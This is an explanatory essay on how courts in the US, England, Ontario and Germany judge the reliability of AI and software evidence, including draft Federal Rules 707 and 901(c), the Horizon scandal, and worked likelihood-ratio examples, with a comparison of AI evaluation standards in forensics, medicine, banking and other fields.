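In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested five questions, now called the Daubert factors:

- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
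- Do standards control how people use it?
- Do the relevant scientists generally accept it?

A judge may admit a method that does badly on one of them. Some state courts still use an older test based only on general acceptance, and the New Jersey judge had to apply that test to TrueAllele.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has four requirements. A party who calls an expert must show that each is more likely than not met, which an amendment in 2023 made explicit. In the warehouse burglary, they would apply to the DNA result like this:

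| Rule 702 | What the prosecutor has to show |
|---|---|
| (a) The expert's knowledge will help the jury | Jurors can't interpret faint DNA peaks by themselves |
| (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | The swab from the phone case gave the program enough to work with |
| (c) It is the product of reliable principles and methods | The program did well in tests on similar mixtures |
| (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case | The analyst used the validated settings and a defensible number of contributors |

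Requirements (c) and (d) correspond closely to PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied.

"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, not how often the method must be right. A judge who is 60% sure that a voice comparison program is reliable can admit its result. But the judge should exclude the result if the program is right only 60% of the time, because that is barely better than a coin toss.

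### When the witness only pressed the button

Suppose software analyses the burglar's phone and labels one man the owner's "key contact". An expert who gave that opinion in court would have to satisfy Rule 702. But the prosecutor could instead call the officer who connected the phone and printed the report. She doesn't know how the software chose the man and offers no opinion of her own, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply, even though the jury hears the same conclusion.

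Other rules leave much of this gap open. Under Rule 902(13), a certificate can establish that a printout came from a particular electronic process. This proves that the printout is *authentic*, meaning it is what the prosecutor claims it is, but an authentic printout can still be wrong. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that a process gives accurate results, but the standard of proof for authenticity is much lower than the one in Rule 702. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a memo to the rules committee that criticized the rule's text for confusing authenticity with reliability. The memo also warned that abolishing the rule could make it harder to authenticate simple machine-generated evidence.

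Andrea Roth, the law professor behind the idea of a new rule, testified at a hearing in January 2026 and spoke to the committee again in May. She used the example of Cellebrite, whose software copies and analyses phones. She believes a judge can currently admit such software's analytical conclusions through a non-expert witness, with no scrutiny under Rule 702, and she called that untenable. She and Nicole Owens, the federal defender from Idaho, would both treat a plain copy of a phone's contents differently. The distinction is sensible because anyone can check a copied message against the phone, but checking the label "key contact" requires knowing how the software defines the term.

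In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026), Christina Cambo, a defence lawyer in insurance cases, described a possible gap in the rules. Rule 703 lets experts rely on material that is not itself admissible, so a radiologist could base an opinion on an AI diagnosis that is never tested separately. The committee's answer is that Rule 702 already covers an expert's reliance on AI. That is formally correct, but it helps only if the judge asks about the software as well as the radiologist's qualifications.

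### The course of Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft Rule 707. Machine-generated output that a party offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers.

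The public could comment on the draft from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. Minutes attached to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), record 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The agenda for the committee's May meeting gives a total of more than 70.

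The committee discussed three new versions on 7 May 2026. One always required an expert to convince the judge that the output was reliable. Another also required an expert at the trial itself, which would have left little difference between Rule 707 and Rule 702. Members preferred the middle course:

- The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
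- The other side must get reasonable notice and a fair opportunity to respond.
- The rule covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated", with a definition from a 2020 law.
- The exemption for simple instruments is gone. A new one covers facts that nobody can reasonably dispute, such as distances from Google Maps, which courts already accept without proof.

Roth pointed out that the draft refers to "providing" an expert, which she took to mean that a written statement might sometimes be enough. The expert could then satisfy the judge before trial and never testify before the jury. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. The draft's explanatory note acknowledges the problem and suggests that judges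 warn jurors not to assume something is reliable because a machine produced it, but a warning seems a weak substitute for cross-examining an expert.

The committee did not publish the new version, choosing first to consult expert panels in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". The statutory definition is loose. It covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, which arguably includes an app that predicts when a bus will arrive.

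The definition may matter less than it seems from the debate, because the draft rule also requires that a person would need expertise to reach the same conclusion. That excludes most bus times and includes most DNA ratios, whatever the software is called. But this condition can also exclude too much. Mark Abramowitz, a lawyer who sues manufacturers, told the committee that companies may soon use AI to answer and sort complaint calls. If the AI files "chest pain" under "heartburn", the error could determine what a company appears to have known. Sorting calls isn't obviously expert work, so Rule 707 might not apply. The same problem could arise when police use software to classify emergency calls.

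On 3 November, Overley (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. For now, federal judges have to decide whether to admit the officer's printout under the existing rules.

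### Five considerations and one voice program

The note to the redraft lists five things a judge would usually consider. They are useful even if the rule never takes effect, because a lawyer can ask about them under Rule 702.

Suppose someone calls from a busy street and leaves a 12-second threat in Spanish on a voicemail. A detective uploads it to a voice comparison program along with a recording of the suspect. The program reports a likelihood ratio of 200 in favour of the same speaker, and the prosecutor wants the detective to read that number to the jury. The program and its figures are invented.

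| Consideration | What the prosecutor can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs good enough, including training data that represent the people in the case? | The vendor trained the program on 9,000 speakers, nearly all of them speaking English | Fails |
| Has anyone validated it in circumstances similar to the case? | The tests used clear calls that lasted at least a minute | Fails |
| What records does it keep, and can others reproduce or audit the output? | It logs the files, version and settings, and gives the same answer every time | Passes |
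| Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can they and the opponent get access? | A university tested this version under a research licence and published the results | Passes |
| Does the opponent know enough about how and why it works? | The defence has the manual, the full test results and a working copy | Passes |

The draft note doesn't weight the considerations, but passing three should not make up for failing two here. The prosecutor has to show that the method is reliable and that someone applied it reliably to this recording. Good logs can't establish that, and the university's good results came from clear calls in English. The judge should exclude the number. The prosecutor would face another obstacle because he has no expert and nothing about the case is exceptional.

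The three passes do make the fault easier to find and correct. With the working copy, a defence expert could run 200 pairs of short, noisy Spanish recordings of the same speaker, and 200 pairs of different speakers. Suppose 60 of the first group and 12 of the second score at least as high as the threat did. The likelihood ratio for a score that high is then:

(60/200) ÷ (12/200) = 5

If the rest of the evidence gives odds of 1 to 4 that the suspect made the call, a likelihood ratio of 200 would raise the probability to 98%, while a ratio of 5 would raise it to only 56%. The prosecutor might reasonably get the ratio of 5 admitted with this new test and an expert to present it.

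### Systems that nobody can explain

Under the draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. That party may overcome the problem by having an expert describe how the system learned and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate.

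The note attributes this kind of opacity to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". Every modern face matcher is opaque in this way, although the note's description makes such opacity sound rare. What the note treats as an exception would therefore decide most disputes about recognition software. In practice, the note's position is close to that of Morrison and colleagues, who would judge such systems by their test results.

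This is reasonable, but "a low rate of error" is too vague. The British face recognition test showed that a modest overall false positive rate can hide a far higher one for Black women. A judge should ask for the false positive rate among people like the defendant, on material like the exhibit.

Cambo told the committee that even the developers of language models can't give an error rate for the models' outputs. That is true of a language model in general, but a laboratory can measure an error rate for a fixed model, prompt and type of document. A party that offers output from an improvised prompt will have no such error rate, which is a good reason to exclude the output.

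### Is a new rule necessary?

The American Bar Association has objected that the rule is redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, similarly argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how the parties present evidence.

Other critics thought the published draft was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that the term "machine-generated evidence" literally covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' association, feared that the rule would impose stricter requirements on surveillance footage and location data that courts routinely admit, the National Law Review reports. The redraft largely addresses this complaint by covering only AI, although Shapiro still worried about common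 technologies that combine AI with other software.

The Justice Department also considers the rule premature because, in its view, parties have not yet started to offer AI output without experts. Owens replied that federal defenders already see this in their cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that it is happening, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony and should have to meet the same standard.

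The scarcity of reported rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A judge usually writes about the officer's printout only if a lawyer objects to it, and a lawyer who doesn't know that the label "key contact" came from AI won't object. Most defendants also plead guilty, so no judge rules on the evidence against them. But nobody has counted how often the problem occurs, and a few examples from defenders can't show that it is common.

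Another weakness of the redundancy claim is that Rule 611 only *allows* a judge to ask for an expert, whereas Rule 707 would *require* the party offering the output to prove that it is reliable. A defendant needs that requirement if the judge is uninterested in software. The strongest reason for hesitation is cost, since the rule would bind defendants too. A defendant who wants to support his alibi with AI analysis of his phone's location data would ordinarily have to find an expert, and he may be much less able to pay for one than the prosecution is.

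Some commenters accept that courts need a rule but want separate standards for machine opinions, not a rule borrowed from those written for people. They urged this in testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for a hearing on 15 January. The committee rejected the proposal because a judge might then have to apply one test to the program and another to the expert who presents its result.

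### The hearsay alternative

Jeffrey Bellin, another scholar of evidence law, has proposed an alternative based on hearsay. *Hearsay* is a statement someone made outside the trial that a party offers to prove its content is true. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it.

The usual view is that a machine can't produce hearsay because it is not a person. The committee considers the hearsay rule unlikely to apply because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But if a party can't question the source of a damaging claim, that could be a reason to exclude the claim, whether the source is a person or a program.

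Under Rule 707, the voice program's output would be admitted once the prosecutor had shown that it was reliable. If courts treated AI conclusions as hearsay, the output would be excluded unless it fitted an exception, or an expert reached her own conclusion and answered questions about it. Judges already know the hearsay rule, but courts would need new exceptions for many kinds of useful software, and those exceptions would probably have to depend on reliability anyway.

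The better approach depends on whether the main danger is a lack of cross-examination or a lack of testing. For a program that behaves the same way every time, testing reveals more. Questioning an expert would not have shown that a score like the one in the voicemail case occurs in 6% of comparisons between different speakers. Hearsay is a better fit for summaries by language models. If a model condenses ten witness interviews, the summary contains what ten people said outside court. The ordinary hearsay rule applies to their words, so a party would still need to call the witnesses even if the summary were reliable.

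### When someone claims the evidence is fake

Rule 707 covers output that everyone agrees came from AI, while draft Rule 901(c) covers evidence that one side calls genuine and the other calls a deepfake. Currently, the party offering a recording only needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video can be enough, even though she would also recognise them in a good fake.

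The draft has two steps:

1. The party who claims that generative AI fabricated the item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Merely asserting it is not enough.
2. If that party succeeds, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

Suppose the odds that the threatening voice message is fake, as the accused claims, start at 1 to 9. An authentication tool flags it, but the recording is a poor copy, and on such copies a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 3. The odds become 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%, which should not be enough to satisfy the first step. Then his lawyer finds that somebody logged into his account from an unknown phone an hour before the message. If that is ten times as probable when the message is fake, and independent of the flag, the odds become 30 to 9, or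 77%. A reasonable person could now think the message was fabricated, so the prosecutor would have to show the judge that it is probably genuine.

Shapiro asked how anyone could pass the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, answered that an item's suspicious origin, such as the device it came from, can be enough. The unknown phone is evidence of that kind. Furman worried that a defendant might pass too easily by swearing that he is not the person in the video. Capra thought the judge would still have to decide whether that statement was enough.

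Capra also described two cases that the draft would have changed. In New York, an appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake that had not been adequately authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was requiring the party offering a video to prove that it isn't fake. In Virginia, a federal court accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. The draft is better than either result because it would protect genuine videos from unsupported accusations and require more proof when there is a real reason for doubt.

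It is unclear how often courts need this. The Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges. Of the 931 who replied, 15 (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake challenge. Most of the others (82%) said they would want some initial showing before looking into such a claim, and a narrow majority favoured changing the rules.

The survey counted only challenges to evidence, so it would miss fakes that nobody challenged. One judge described a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstruction after fabricating audiovisual evidence that led to another person's indictment. Fewer than half of the judges responded, and Furman suggested that the problem may appear first in state courts, for example in family cases. Still, if judges were seeing deepfake disputes every month, a survey of this size would have detected it.

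At the October panels, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she doesn't expect there to be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't distinguish the newest models' output from real media, and that this output costs almost nothing to make. Furman replied that the courts haven't seen many such cases, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA*.

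If Anderson is right, judges won't be able to detect fakes by looking either. The draft would still help, because it would push the party offering a recording to bring evidence of where the file came from and who handled it. Its weakest part is that it covers only generative AI. A defendant who objects to a recording rarely knows whether someone cloned his voice or spliced together old voicemails. Furman raised the possibility of covering every kind of fakery, but Capra had reservations because that would disturb settled law on matters such as social media posts.

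The committee plans to keep its draft ready in case deepfakes become common. Meanwhile, lawyers may try to persuade juries that no recording can be trusted any more. The draft note points out that judges can already stop this. It cites a case in which a court excluded a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

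### The English presumption and Horizon

In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. Critics found this a pointless formality for reliable machines, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was in working order. The party who disputes a record has to produce some evidence of a fault before the other side must prove that the computer worked.

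This saves time when nobody has a real reason to doubt the record. If the warehouse door's log shows that an employee's card opened it at 2.14 a.m., few courts need an engineer to explain how the lock works.

The Post Office's Horizon accounting system reported false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, many on the basis of its figures. To rebut the presumption that the system was working properly, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of its faults, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which built Horizon, held that evidence. Seema Misra's lawyers asked for more data about Horizon before her trial in 2010 and did not get what they needed. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

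In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021, and an Act of Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. The presumption contributed to these convictions, as did the Post Office's failures to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew. The presumption made those failures much more damaging, because a sub-postmaster who received no disclosure had no evidence with which to question the figures.

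In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device records, such as a text message. The call closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law. The statutory forensic code doesn't cover a company's accounting system, so it is no substitute for changing the presumption.

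The presumption is an even worse fit for AI than it was for Horizon. A face matcher that returns the wrong man may be working as designed, because some false positives are normal. Asking whether the computer was operating properly would not reveal the error. In many cases an expert will present the result, and English courts expect expert opinion to be reliable. But the risk is greatest when AI output arrives as an ordinary business record, such as a shop's automated report that a particular customer stole something.

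Any replacement should at least distinguish simple records from inferences. The party relying on an inference could be required to show how often the system is wrong and disclose its known faults before the other side has to prove anything.

### Ontario and Germany

A proposal in Ontario would require any party relying on AI-generated evidence to disclose that fact and provide information about the evidence. This addresses the problem that caused so many sub-postmasters to lose, since nobody can challenge a system without knowing what it is or how it works. Disclosure is also cheaper than requiring an expert in every case. But the other side must be able to understand the information, and a defendant without an expert may gain little from a hundred pages of test results.

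German criminal courts use *free evaluation of evidence*. Under section 261 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the court decides according to the conviction it has formed from the whole trial. Germany has no general equivalent of a Daubert hearing, which makes some sense because no separate jury needs protection from unreliable science. Professional judges decide, often together with lay judges, and the court must give written reasons. An appeal court can overturn a verdict if those reasons have gaps or contradict logic or established scientific knowledge.

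Since the 1990s, German courts have treated approved speed cameras as standardised methods. A judge can normally rely on a reading after stating the type of device and the margin of error, without examining how the camera works, unless there is a concrete sign of a fault. This resembles the English presumption and creates the same difficulty, because a driver who can't see the data will struggle to find such a sign.

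In 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of a driver who had asked for measurement data that were not in the court file. It held that the right to a fair trial generally entitles the accused to relevant information held by the authorities, so that he can look for a fault himself. He has to ask in good time, and if his expert finds nothing wrong, the court may still rely on the camera's measurement.

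## How evaluation standards differ across domains

A German court can rely on a speed camera's reading partly because a national institute approved that type of camera before the police could use it. Most forensic AI tools are used in casework without official approval. Medicine, banking and several other fields have had to decide how good an AI tool must be, and some require less than forensic science does.

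### Six fields and their current rules

Forensic laboratories in England and Wales work under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2*. The code still applies, although the Regulator expects a proposed new biometrics framework to absorb his role. The United States has no equivalent national code.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell most higher-risk medical devices. Its main guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft from January 2025, which the agency hopes to finalise by autumn 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Its guidance on planned changes is final, and the current version dates from August 2025. For generative AI, the agency has only a discussion paper, which it published in August 2026 to collect opinions (FDA,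 2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued to American banks on 17 April 2026, replaces the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. It describes good practice but isn't enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe banking. It doesn't cover generative AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, another bank regulator, announces a plan to ask for information about how banks use generative AI.

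In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers often use software to find them. No official standard covers that software, but Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a response and limits the search to what is proportionate to the case. Federal judges have accepted AI-assisted review under these rules since 2012.

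The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, is a guide for people who investigate war crimes using online videos and satellite images. It is mainly about how investigators handle material. AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol* lists some of its principles, such as keeping a file authentic, documenting who has held it, and stating the purpose of the investigation. The first version of the protocol dates from 2020, before today's video generators, but people still teach it. The National Human Rights Commission of Thailand (2026) held a session on it in May with UN support. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs* (2025) explains that AI is becoming more common in this work because there is too much material to check by hand.

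Developers of the most capable general-purpose models write their own standards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both have been revised and are still in use. They describe dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each company intends to have in place for a model with those abilities. The EU AI Act adds some legal duties.

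The table compares typical practice in England and Wales for forensics, and in the United States for medicine, banking and civil review.

| | Criminal forensics | Medical devices | Bank models and crime monitoring | Civil document review | Open-source human rights work | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | A method for a stated use | A device for its intended use | A model for a business purpose | The search in one lawsuit | Mainly each item's origin and content | A model's dangerous abilities and behaviour |
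| Tester | The laboratory, with a separate evaluator | The manufacturer, and FDA reviews the evidence | The bank or experts it hires | Each side's lawyers and their vendors | The investigators | The developer, sometimes with outsiders |
| Testing before use? | Yes | Yes, if the device needs FDA's permission | Generally, but an urgent need can come first | Partly, since sampling continues during the review | No general rule for software | Usually before release, but often after staff have started using the model |
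| Error people fear more | False positive | Often a missed disease | A bad loan, or a missed crime | A missed document, or handing over a privileged one | Accepting a fake | A missed danger |
| Updates | New validation if results could change | FDA can agree to planned changes in advance | Checks that depend on how much the model matters | New samples in the same lawsuit | No set rule | New tests for much stronger models |
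| Can affected people contest a result? | Yes at trial, but seldom if it was only a lead | They can ask for another test, or sue after harm | Seldom, if the bank suspects a crime | Yes, the other side can go to the judge | Yes, if the case reaches court | They have no regular way to do so |
| Who learns of failures? | The Regulator, and often both sides in the case | FDA, through compulsory reports of serious harm | The bank, and supervisors who examine it | The two sides, if they notice | The organisation, unless it publishes a correction | The developer, and EU authorities for serious incidents |

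AI products that draft reports on chest X-rays need FDA's permission to be sold, which can take a long time. By June 2026, at least two such products had a designation that helps speed up FDA's review but doesn't permit their sale, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Software that drafts police reports faces no comparable review, and police departments already use it.

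### One classifier in three settings

The same tool can be good enough in one field and unacceptable in another. Suppose a classifier has 95% *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 95% of the cases it should flag, and 95% *specificity*, meaning it leaves 95% of the others alone. Its false positive rate is therefore 5%. If 1% of 10,000 cases are real, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
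|---|---|---|
| 100 real cases | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 other cases | 495 | 9,405 |

The share of flags that are right is:

95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

In medical screening, the classifier might look for a cancer on scans, and everyone it flags would have a second test. Suppose that test finds 90% of cancers, wrongly flags 2% of healthy people, and makes its mistakes independently of the classifier. Among the people the classifier flagged, about 86 of the 95 with cancer would test positive again, but only about 10 of the 495 healthy people would, so about nine in ten of the remaining positives would be correct. A person the classifier clears has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of having the cancer. Screening may therefore work well even though only 16% of the people the classifier flags have cancer, provided the second test is quick and safe. If the second test is an operation, 495 unnecessary operations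 could be far too many.

In a bank, the classifier might flag customers for possible money laundering. If an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert, 590 alerts take about 197 hours, or roughly two hours for each real case. Checking all 10,000 customers would take over 3,300 hours. Many banks would accept such a classifier, as long as the analyst really reviews the alerts. If the bank automatically closed every flagged account, 495 innocent customers would lose their accounts. The figures also depend heavily on how common the crime is. If only one customer in 1,000 were laundering money, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be right.

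Now suppose the classifier looks for forged invoices, and prosecutors charge everyone whose invoice it flags. If courts convicted on the flag alone, 495 of the 590 people convicted would be innocent. No further test would clear them unless their lawyers could arrange one.

The flag still has some value as evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. Courts don't put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but suppose it meant a 99% probability of guilt. Starting from a 1% probability, the other evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 9,800 without the flag and about 520 with it. A flag can therefore strengthen a case, but most of the proof must come from other evidence. In a real trial, the starting odds should come from the facts about the defendant, and an expert should report the likelihood ratio of 19, not the 16% probability of guilt.

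Raising the threshold would help the prosecutor but harm the patients. If it increased specificity to 99.9% but cut sensitivity to 60%, about 86% of flags would be right. That would be a much better basis for investigating someone, though about one flagged invoice in seven would still be genuine. With the same change, screening would miss 40 of the 100 cancers.

### Why the standards differ

Evaluation standards differ partly because some fields find out sooner than others that a model was wrong. A bank learns within a few years which borrowers failed to repay, so it can compare its model's predictions with what happened, which the Federal Reserve calls *outcomes analysis*. Feedback in cancer screening is slower and less complete because doctors seldom biopsy someone with a clear scan, although a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually.

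Detecting money laundering resembles a police investigation in that a bank may report a suspicious customer and never learn whether the customer committed a crime. The bank can count how many alerts its analysts thought worth reporting, but this only measures how well the model's alerts match the analysts' judgment. Banking guidance on models isn't enforceable, so it doesn't compel banks to make up for this poor feedback with more testing in advance. It also excludes software that only applies fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so an alert for every cash deposit just under $10,000 might not count as a model.

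Approval before sale makes sense for medical devices because one company sells the same product to many hospitals, and few hospitals could test it properly themselves. The same is true of face search and DNA software, yet investigators can buy these tools without approval. The likely reason is that the law relies on trials to filter out bad evidence.

In civil cases, it is fairly realistic to expect the opposing side to challenge unreliable results. A company that suspects its opponent's software missed some emails can ask the judge for a sample of the discarded documents or another search, and both sides often have the money to argue about it. In criminal cases, trials filter out much less unreliable evidence than their rules suggest, because many defendants plead guilty and investigative leads may never come up in court.

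Secrecy weakens outside checks in several fields. US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported him as suspicious, because the warning could prompt a real criminal to move his money. But an innocent customer then can't correct the mistake that led to the report. Frontier AI developers have a good reason to keep some test results private, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could be dangerous. But this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the tests were any good.

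Delay also does more harm in some domains than in others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly designed framework could keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, but its concern is reasonable, because a patient can die of a cancer that an unavailable tool would have detected. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

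Delay can harm people in policing too, since an unidentified rapist may attack again. But the FDA's practice of accepting weaker tests before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward would work badly there, because monitoring can only make up for weaker tests if someone discovers the errors, and investigators often don't. The incentives are worse still for frontier models, because developers lose money by delaying a release, while other people bear much of the risk of releasing sooner.

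### What could move to forensics

The most ambitious idea is for a public body to test forensic tools before anyone uses them. Biometric Update's *Biometrics experts call for creation of FDA style government body* describes a 2020 proposal for a federal office to regulate face recognition. Manufacturers would have to state each product's intended use, and riskier uses would face stricter controls.

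The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that never became law, covered all forensic software. It would have required NIST to test programs on realistic samples, including incomplete and contaminated ones, and publish the results. Courts could have admitted a program's output only if the developer had submitted the program for testing and had not materially changed it since. Defendants would have received the source code and a working copy of the program. The bill's sponsors objected to convictions based on code that the accused had no chance to see, according to *Black Box Algorithms' Use in Criminal Justice System Tackled by Bill* (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2024).

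The proposal set no minimum accuracy, so it would not really have created a forensic equivalent of the FDA. A program could have done badly in NIST's tests and still met the condition for use in court, though the defence could then have shown the jury those results. This may be a sensible compromise, because an official pass could persuade judges to stop asking questions, as approval of a speed camera tends to do, even if the recording in the case is of much lower quality than any in the test.

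A central test needn't replace local ones. The Justice Department's objection to general tests, that every laboratory has its own instruments and staff, applies here too, but the English code already lets a laboratory rely on someone else's validation data if it checks the data against its own needs and shows that its staff can use the method. Central testing could therefore save laboratories work and give the defence test results to read.

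Cost is a more serious problem, because a university that gives its software away may not be able to pay for repeated tests as a large vendor can. Approval also wouldn't control how people use a tool. Doctors may use an approved device for purposes the FDA never reviewed, and a detective could treat the output of a tool approved only for generating leads as grounds for an arrest. The best candidates for central testing are the few programs that many agencies use, with public funding for the tests and published results for each version.

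Incident reporting would be easier to adopt, and England and Wales already have much of it. A laboratory has to tell the Forensic Science Regulator about faulty work that could affect an investigation or a trial. It must do so at the earliest opportunity after confirming a quality failure, without waiting for a long review to finish. Its later report covers how the fault was discovered, the root cause, and whether one case or several are affected.

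The FDA's rules place a similar duty on manufacturers, and forensic rules should do the same. Suppose 40 laboratories use the same DNA program, and each gets one strange likelihood ratio a year. Each laboratory may reasonably blame a poor sample, but someone who hears about all 40 results will start looking for a bug.

Some defence lawyers will use failure reports to attack old convictions, and laboratories and vendors may object to reporting for that reason. This could also tempt laboratories to define a failure as narrowly as possible. But hiding a fault to protect convictions would defeat the purpose of reporting it, since some of those convictions may be wrong. A more practical objection is that there would be too many reports. Most face search candidates are innocent even when the software works normally, so the regulator could not keep up with an individual report on each one. Police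 could publish totals for those candidates, and report individually whenever they arrested or searched the wrong person.

Planned-change rules are promising for tools that need frequent updates. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA asks a manufacturer to describe in advance the changes it expects to make, their possible effects, and how it will develop, test and introduce them. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

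A plan for updating a detector of cloned voices might allow the vendor to add recordings from new voice generators every three months. Each new version would have to keep its false positive rate below 1% on clean files and below 3% on files from messaging apps, and catch at least as many old fakes as the previous version. If it failed, laboratories would continue using the previous version. Even if it passed, they would keep a copy of the previous version in case someone needed to rerun an earlier case.

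Defence lawyers could object that no outsider may have seen the version used against their client. The FDA at least reviews the plan, but most forensic tools have no regulator who could do that. If the vendor tests every version on the same recordings, it will also gradually tune the detector to them. The English code contains a similar warning about repeating a validation on the same dataset. The plan should therefore require an independent laboratory to run the test on new recordings that the vendor hasn't heard. Under the code, a change that could affect results would still need new validation, but everyone would know in advance what that validation had to show.

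Another useful idea in the FDA's discussion paper is *shadow deployment*, in which a tool runs on real cases without influencing decisions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists it among the ways a company could confirm that a device works in practice. Police could run a new face search program alongside the old one for six months and keep its candidates hidden from detectives. They would learn how it performs on real burglary footage, though in many cases they still wouldn't know who the burglar was. They would also need a rule for when the hidden result points to someone other than a suspect awaiting trial. The prosecution should then tell the defence, even if doing so compromises the experiment.

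The FDA asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to a patient any less directive. Police should likewise ask whether the label "investigative lead only" makes an AI tool's output any less directive.

Police could adopt some banking practices at little cost. The Federal Reserve describes an inventory of every model in use and reviewers with enough authority to force a change. It also advises banks to look for assumptions that several models share, because those models could all fail together. A police force could do the same for its face search and voice comparison tools. Small forces may not have anyone qualified to review a model, but they could share a reviewer.

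### Where forensics is stricter

Forensic science requires experts to state how much weight a particular conclusion deserves, which the other five fields rarely do. The English code requires a report to explain, where relevant, how uncertainty may affect the findings. A DNA analyst is expected to give a likelihood ratio for the specific sample and defendant. A radiologist, by contrast, can tell a patient that a scan needs another look without giving a likelihood ratio. A bank judges its model over thousands of customers, and lawyers in a civil case estimate how many relevant documents the whole search found.

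This difference is reasonable, because a patient can have another test and a bank can absorb some bad loans, but a court has to decide about one person, and an average error rate can badly mislead it. In the invoice example, the 5% false positive rate might be 1% for printed invoices and 20% for photographs of handwritten ones. The average is adequate for a bank that sees both kinds every day, but the 20% rate is the relevant one for a defendant with a handwritten invoice. It lowers the likelihood ratio of the flag from 19 to less than 5, assuming that sensitivity stays the same.

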